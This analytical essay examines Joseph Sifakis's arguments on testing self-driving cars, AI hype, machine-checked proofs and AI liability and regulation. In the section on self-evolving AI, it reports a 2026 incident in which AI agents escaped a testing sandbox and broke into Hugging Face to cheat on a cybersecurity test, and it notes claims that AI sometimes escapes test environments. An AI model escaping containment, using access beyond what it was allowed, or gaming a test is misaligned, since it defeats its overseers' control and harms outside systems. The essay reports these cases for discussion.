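The defects other than collisions were mostly broken traffic rules and software failures. The 27.3% doesn't measure how often these programs would fail in ordinary traffic, because the team chose difficult cases. A low score can also be misleading. Autoware, for example, had no lane-changing defects because it never changed lanes. Li and colleagues acknowledge the objection that industrial autopilots, built with more care, are undoubtedly more trustworthy.

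In a follow-up paper, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues added four end-to-end AI autopilots, in which a trained network does all the driving. They focused on two assumptions that make testing manageable. They call an autopilot rational if passing a hard test means that it also passes easier versions, and determinate if passing a manoeuvre from the start means that it would also pass from any point along the way. Most of the eight autopilots lacked these properties, and without them a tester can't infer from one result how an autopilot would do in similar tests.

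All four end-to-end autopilots had safety failures in cases easier than ones they had passed, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% in the scenarios affected. Of the four modular programs, only Apollo had such failures. One end-to-end autopilot, LMDrive, merged in front of a car 35 metres away but waited when the team added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, although the second car should have made no difference.

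When Sifakis wrote in 2026 that AI driving agents are not rational, he cited the 2024 tests, in which only Apollo behaved irrationally. The 2025 results support his claim much better. They also show that dividing an autopilot into modules is not enough to make it rational, since the modular programs misjudged when to go in 47.5% to 61.2% of the cases at yield signs, not much less often than the end-to-end ones. The results also complicate his scheme, which lists rationality among the cognitive properties that behaviour can't reveal, because the systems' behaviour was enough to prove that several are not rational, even though it couldn't prove that any system is.

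### What can miles prove?

Sifakis has long objected to using mileage as evidence of safety. In 2018 he criticised carmakers for certifying their own autonomy features and for treating a huge number of passed tests as sufficient. In 2023 he wrote that even 10 billion simulated miles don't show that a car is safe unless someone relates them to real roads, traffic and weather. He repeated the point to Wu at the launch of a robotaxi research project in October 2026, adding that the industry still lacks a good way to decide which dangerous scenarios its tests must cover.

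Li and colleagues extend the objection to the incident rates that companies publish. For example, a car might join a main road at constant speed without looking. If another vehicle is travelling at the same speed and the danger zone extends 5 metres either side of the merge point, the two can collide only if their distances from that point differ by 10 metres or less. If the difference is equally likely to be anything up to 100 metres, the careless car avoids a collision in 90% of its merges. The team concludes that one should count conflicts and how they ended, not miles.

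This argument is strong against using distance alone as evidence of safety, but weaker against using crash rates on real roads, because a car that never checked for traffic would soon have a very high crash rate. Real traffic also produces conflicts at their natural frequency, which simulated miles may not.

Sifakis wants safety-critical systems to fail only about once in 100 million hours, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ requires enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5%, which gives T ≈ 3/λ. For λ = 10⁻⁸, that is 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or 7.5 billion miles at an assumed average of 25 mph.

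Waymo has the largest body of evidence to compare with Sifakis's figure, having analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), the company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At 25 mph, those miles amount to about 10.8 million hours, one twenty-eighth of the hours needed to demonstrate Sifakis's figure. Even with no failures, that many hours would only show a failure rate below about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

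A car can be safer than human drivers without anyone having proved that it meets Sifakis's figure. Injury crashes are common enough to compare after 270 million miles, and the analysis is good evidence that Waymo's cars cause less harm than human drivers where they operate, though the company did the analysis itself. But 270 million miles are too few to establish a rate of one failure in 2.5 billion miles, which is what 10⁻⁸ per hour means at 25 miles per hour. Human drivers don't come close to that rate, even counting only fatal crashes.

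An injury rate can miss driving failures, as the freeway suspension of November 2026 shows. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept running on city streets. In 2019, Harel and colleagues had named poorly marked diversions and police instructions as things that human drivers handle routinely but that would be hard for autonomous vehicles. Li and colleagues' method would not have caught the problem, because it assumes roads without temporary construction sites.

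Some failures appear only when many cars interact. Sifakis describes a fleet that blocked an intersection for hours because each car followed its own logic, and cites news reports about Waymo's cars during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. He told Wu that cars need a kind of social intelligence to make way for others, including ambulances. He also said that operating in a limited area is very different from operating anywhere, and that manoeuvres which are reliable separately may not be reliable in sequence. That last point matters for the 2024 tests, which examine one manoeuvre at a time. Li and colleagues rely on a separate theoretical result that a journey made up of safe manoeuvres is safe under certain assumptions about the autopilot.

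Sifakis would trust an autopilot whose decisions are rational and reproducible, whose safe manoeuvres provably combine into safe journeys, and whose tests cover the dangerous situations. He prefers to use conventional software for the decisions and AI only for perception. He calls the argument that AI is "good enough" for some applications "a dangerous lure". But if Waymo's figure is right, its cars had 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had on the same roads, and keeping those cars off the road until someone could prove they met the 10⁻⁸ standard would have led to more injury crashes.

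## What does he say about AI hype, and does it hold up?

Sifakis has distrusted the AI industry's claims about intelligence since well before chatbots became popular, and he distrusts them as much as its claims about self-driving cars. Since 2019 he has changed his mind about what AI can do, but his view of what would justify trusting it has hardly changed.

### From gurus to companies

In 2019 he told Calude that the singularity, the supposed moment when computers overtake human intelligence, was a "completely crazy idea" based on silly arguments about the number of transistors. He blamed the media for spreading it, and for forgetting the nonsense Elon Musk had talked two years earlier. He thought AI was in a hype cycle, in which a success raises expectations too far and disappointment follows. Formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include model checking, had already been through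 one, and he said almost nobody talked about them any more.

He did warn, though, that if machines distributed resources or managed cities, transport and health, they might make decisions that people neither understand nor control. He also said that a computer could not yet replace a teacher, or completely replace a doctor "or even a driver". The claim about drivers no longer holds, at least on the streets where Waymo's driverless cars operate.

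His 2022 book is called *Understanding and Changing the World*. He had already explained the idea in the title to Calude, saying that knowledge lets people understand the world, which is science, and change it, which is engineering.

By 2026 his main target had shifted from gurus to companies. That July he discussed the philosophy and ethics of AI with the Greek magazine Athens Voice, in Γούναρης's (Gounaris) *Ιωσήφ Σηφάκης* (2026). The same month he told China's state broadcaster, in 央视新闻's (CCTV News) *图灵奖得主约瑟夫·希发基思* (2026), that some technology giants preach technological determinism, by which he means the doctrine that machines will inevitably defeat humans, so people should adapt to them. He wants AI that explains its advice clearly enough for a person to do more than accept or reject it.

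In his September paper, Sifakis dismisses existing agents as unreliable helpers that can book a restaurant table or summarise a document. A month later, in Shanghai, he credited AI with much more. He said that it already beats people at some tasks, shows signs of improving itself and occasionally escapes from test environments, according to *图灵奖得主斯发基斯*, a report by 蒋 (Jiang, 2026) for the Chinese outlet Jiemian. The next day, he told Wu that teams of agents may be better than people at finding flaws in complex digital infrastructure. He still denies that these systems understand the real world or can make safe decisions in it.

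He also rejects the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived. In the September paper, Sifakis says that AGI's proponents suggest AI has already reached its goals through machine learning alone, but not all of them do. Demis Hassabis, who founded the AI company DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (2026). He defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Sifakis instead asks whether machines can take over complicated jobs in the physical world with little human help, so they could agree about every current system and still disagree about how close AGI is.

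### Does reasoning come from scale?

The September paper describes three ways to make machines reason: enlarging the model and its training data, combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning engines, or having the system learn a model of how the world changes. Sifakis calls the first a "technically unfounded gamble" and a business strategy disguised as science, because it justifies enormous investments that only the richest companies can afford. The only source he cites for calling it a gamble is a personal communication.

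Mathematical results from autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with this. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result implies two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem, an open problem since the late 1970s, is that no formula-like recipe with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, a quantity closely related to the determinant. Finding a correct proof that experts had failed to find for decades is a clear case of reasoning.

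Sifakis could reply that size alone didn't produce these results. Companies also train their models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and let them use tools. Both VP ≠ VNP proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, and pairing a neural network with a symbolic engine is the second of his three approaches. This reply supports part of his claim, but it is weaker for the local smoothing proof, which existed a day before anyone had a Lean version. The checker confirmed that argument but doesn't seem to have found it.

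"Unfounded" may still be a fair word for the bet when companies made it, since no theory guaranteed that larger models would learn to reason. But a bet can succeed without a theory behind it. Model checking became useful even though the jury for Sifakis's own thesis in 1979 had a sound theoretical reason to doubt that it ever would.

OpenAI's figures on its own research give him more support. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The doubling in seven months suggests that the technology is not at a dead end. But agents that fail at more than half of such tasks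 need someone to check their results, and all of this work happens on computers, where mistakes are usually easy to undo.

The gap between 79% and 25% also fits what Sifakis calls the "destruction-construction asymmetry" (translated from Jiang's Chinese). He thinks agents are good at finding counterexamples and security holes but bad at building things that work in real life. There is good reason to expect this, because an attacker needs only one hole and knows at once when the attack has worked, while a builder has to get everything right and may not learn of a mistake for years. If that is the explanation, the asymmetry should shrink wherever builders can find out just as quickly and reliably whether their work is correct, as they do in mathematics.

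He also relies on business surveys. The consultancy Gartner predicts that companies will cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027, and its rival Forrester found that about three-quarters of enterprises were adopting agents but very few were running them in production. These numbers are evidence of hype among vendors, but weaker evidence about what agents can do, because Gartner's reasons for the cancellations include rising costs and unclear business value, which can end a project even if its agents work well.

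### Can a machine's proof count as knowledge?

Sifakis told Calude that people who expect big data to replace science don't see that there are different kinds of knowledge. A fact, such as the temperature in Athens today, is the simplest kind. People generalise from facts, and a generalisation becomes scientific knowledge when a mathematical model explains it. Mathematics is different because anyone who accepts the axioms must accept the theorems forever. He classed the results of machine learning as only empirical generalisations, because nobody can explain how the system arrived at them, and as an engineer he would not trust them.

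This ranking depends on how people justify a statement, but he objects to how machines find one. The two are hard to separate for a network that predicts the weather, because its record of past forecasts is the main reason to believe the next one. But a mathematician may get the idea for a proof in a dream, and the theorem is no less certain if every step follows.

Calude tested the point by asking whether a mathematician would be satisfied with reasons, but no proof, for believing the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Sifakis answered that even a proof is not enough, because it has to be readable and checked by other people. He said many people had announced a proof of Fermat's theorem and been wrong.

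A Lean proof meets the checking half of his test better than most human proofs do. The checker accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from something already proved, and it applies the same rules whether a person or a neural network wrote the proof. The readability half is harder to meet, because a formal proof can be too long for anyone to read, and Calude and Sifakis agreed that someone with the right education should be able to understand a proof. But Sifakis can't insist on readability without rejecting his own best-known work. When a model checker searches 20,000 states and finds none of them dangerous, nobody reads the search. People trust the result because they trust the algorithm. A machine-checked theorem, whoever wrote its proof, is mathematical knowledge by the standard he has applied to his own tools since the 1970s.

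The same applies to software, where the results bear directly on his career. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem. Its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. By comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Proofs by hand had always depended, as Sifakis complained, on the cleverness of the person writing them. The new proofs remove much of that dependence without restricting programs to a finite number of states. Writing them is also constructive work, which counts against a general version of his asymmetry.

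Such proofs can be narrow. One of Anthropic's examples is a proof about a library for RISC-V, a family of computer chips. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or whether the library computes the right answer. A person still has to decide which properties matter and check that the formal statement expresses them. Sifakis left verification in the 1990s partly because engineers find this so hard for complex systems, and a faster prover doesn't make it easier.

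Whitfield Diffie, who won the Turing Award in 2015, is optimistic. At a Beijing conference in June 2026, he argued that engineers should write a formal specification, then the program, then a proof that the program meets the specification, and that AI will do the proving (智东西 [Zhidongxi], *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主*, 2026). If he is right, AI could end the winter in formal methods that Sifakis described to Calude, but only for conventional software. Claude's proofs guarantee the libraries, not Claude itself, and Sifakis's claim that nobody can give a comparable guarantee for a large neural network still stands.

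### Who gains from talk of self-evolving AI?

In Shanghai, Sifakis said that the story of AI's self-evolution "serves the interests of some companies" (translated from Jiang's report). He said it gives them an excuse for deploying unsafe systems and lets developers shed some of their responsibility. The next day, he told Wu that when companies show off agents that find vulnerabilities and organise cyberattacks, they may also be putting pressure on the public and governments. He described this pressure with a Chinese word that translates as "blackmail" or "coercion", but added that the risk to cybersecurity is real.

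A company can profit from warning that its product is dangerous, because the warning also makes the product sound powerful. But the warning could still be true. If a motive were reason enough to discount a claim, we would also have to discount Sifakis's praise for Chinese AI policy, which he gave to China's state broadcaster.

Some of the people who warn about AI also have little to gain from doing so. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly criticised both companies, according to Huxiu's *AI的吹哨人* (2026). Constantinos Daskalakis, a Greek computer scientist at MIT, said the same month that the danger of humans losing control of AI is real and not hypothetical, according to the headline of Zachioti (2026), *Δασκαλάκης (ΜΙΤ)*, in HuffPost Greece. Cretalive's *Κωνσταντίνος Δασκαλάκης για Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*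 (2026) quotes him, in translation, as saying that the risk of unpredictable behaviour "is already real". He is concerned about agents that run code on their own and work together, which does not require superintelligence. He wants strict safeguards, regulation, and AI systems built for defence, because powerful models are spreading too widely for anyone to stop their development completely.

Daskalakis and Sifakis are closer than their headlines suggest, but an incident from July 2026 shows where they would differ. OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in order to cheat on a cybersecurity test. MIT Technology Review describes the case in *当AI失控，谁来担责？* ("When AI gets out of control, who is responsible?", 2026). Daskalakis would say that the agents behaved unpredictably and slipped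 out of human control, while Sifakis would say that a company ran a system it had failed to contain. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither requires a machine that evolves or wants to survive. Sifakis himself had warned in 2019 of machines whose decisions people cannot control. In Shanghai, he said the urgent task was to govern existing systems, not to prepare for self-evolution, according to ITHome's *图灵奖得主约瑟夫·斯发基斯呼吁建立全球AI监管标准* (2026), which was based on notes he had not reviewed.

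His fear that such talk excuses developers is the least convincing part of the argument. A company that has publicly said its product might escape control will find it harder to claim later that nobody could have foreseen this. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers to block further work on the most advanced models. The plaintiffs cite warnings by the companies' own leaders as part of the case against them, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

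### Liability or a slower pace?

Sifakis's preference for liability follows from his view of machines. In the September paper he says an agent is not responsible for a forbidden act if it did not know that its norms forbid it. Nobody can look up what a large neural network knows, so nobody can settle whether it is responsible in this sense. Even if they could, punishing it would achieve nothing, because a machine can't suffer from a fine or a prison sentence. Responsibility therefore has to fall on people. He told Wu that developers must not escape it by arguing that their system was too clever or acted on its own.

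Sifakis calls guidelines for "responsible" or "ethical" AI wishful thinking. When a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a truck and the Tesla's driver died, that was a safety failure, and so is a chatbot that explains how to build a bomb. Calling either one unethical implies that the machine made a choice. He compares this to calling a scheduler, the program that divides a processor's time among tasks, immoral because it treats some tasks unfairly. The distinction is useful because courts and regulators know how to deal with defective products. But he is too hard on the guidelines. He concedes that they help shape regulation, and regulators have to start from some statement of what they want.

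In October he told Wu that he opposes slowing down technical progress as a way to make AI safe, because the real problem is who bears responsibility. That is an argument for liability, but not against a slower pace. Liability also has a well-known gap. Suppose a company worth W runs a risk p of causing harm H. Society's expected loss is pH, but the company can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is only

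p × min(H, W).

Removing a 1% risk of a $1 trillion disaster would be worth up to $10 billion. A company worth $100 billion, thinking only of its own losses, would spend no more than $1 billion. The larger the possible disaster, the less the threat of a lawsuit helps prevent it, and the stronger the case for acting beforehand.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for acting beforehand in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new model for research on capabilities.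 Holding back its own products is a sacrifice for the company, which is some evidence against Sifakis's account of corporate motives, though the sacrifice may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will judge whether the safeguards are good enough to end it. Sifakis objects to this kind of arrangement. He told Calude in 2019 that a builder who certifies its own system can cheat, and he told Wu that he also rejects assessment bodies set up by AI companies. An independent assessor would make a pause more credible and could use the time to do its work. A discussion draft in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, combines the two approaches. According to Transformer's *The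 strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Sifakis told his Shanghai audience that the United States refuses to regulate AI and leaves companies to regulate themselves, while China and the European Union try to prevent harm. His account of the United States was already out of date, because in June 2026 the US Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result licensing in practice, but the administration has kept its testing framework secret, so it falls short of the open, common standard Sifakis wants.

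His own proposal also leaves a difficulty unresolved. He says that an unsafe system should not be used, that independent bodies should decide what is safe, and that nobody yet has adequate methods for testing an AI system's behaviour, let alone its reasoning. An assessor who accepted all three claims would have to reject AI for most critical uses until the science improved. That would delay deployment far longer than Amodei's six weeks, even if research continued at full speed.
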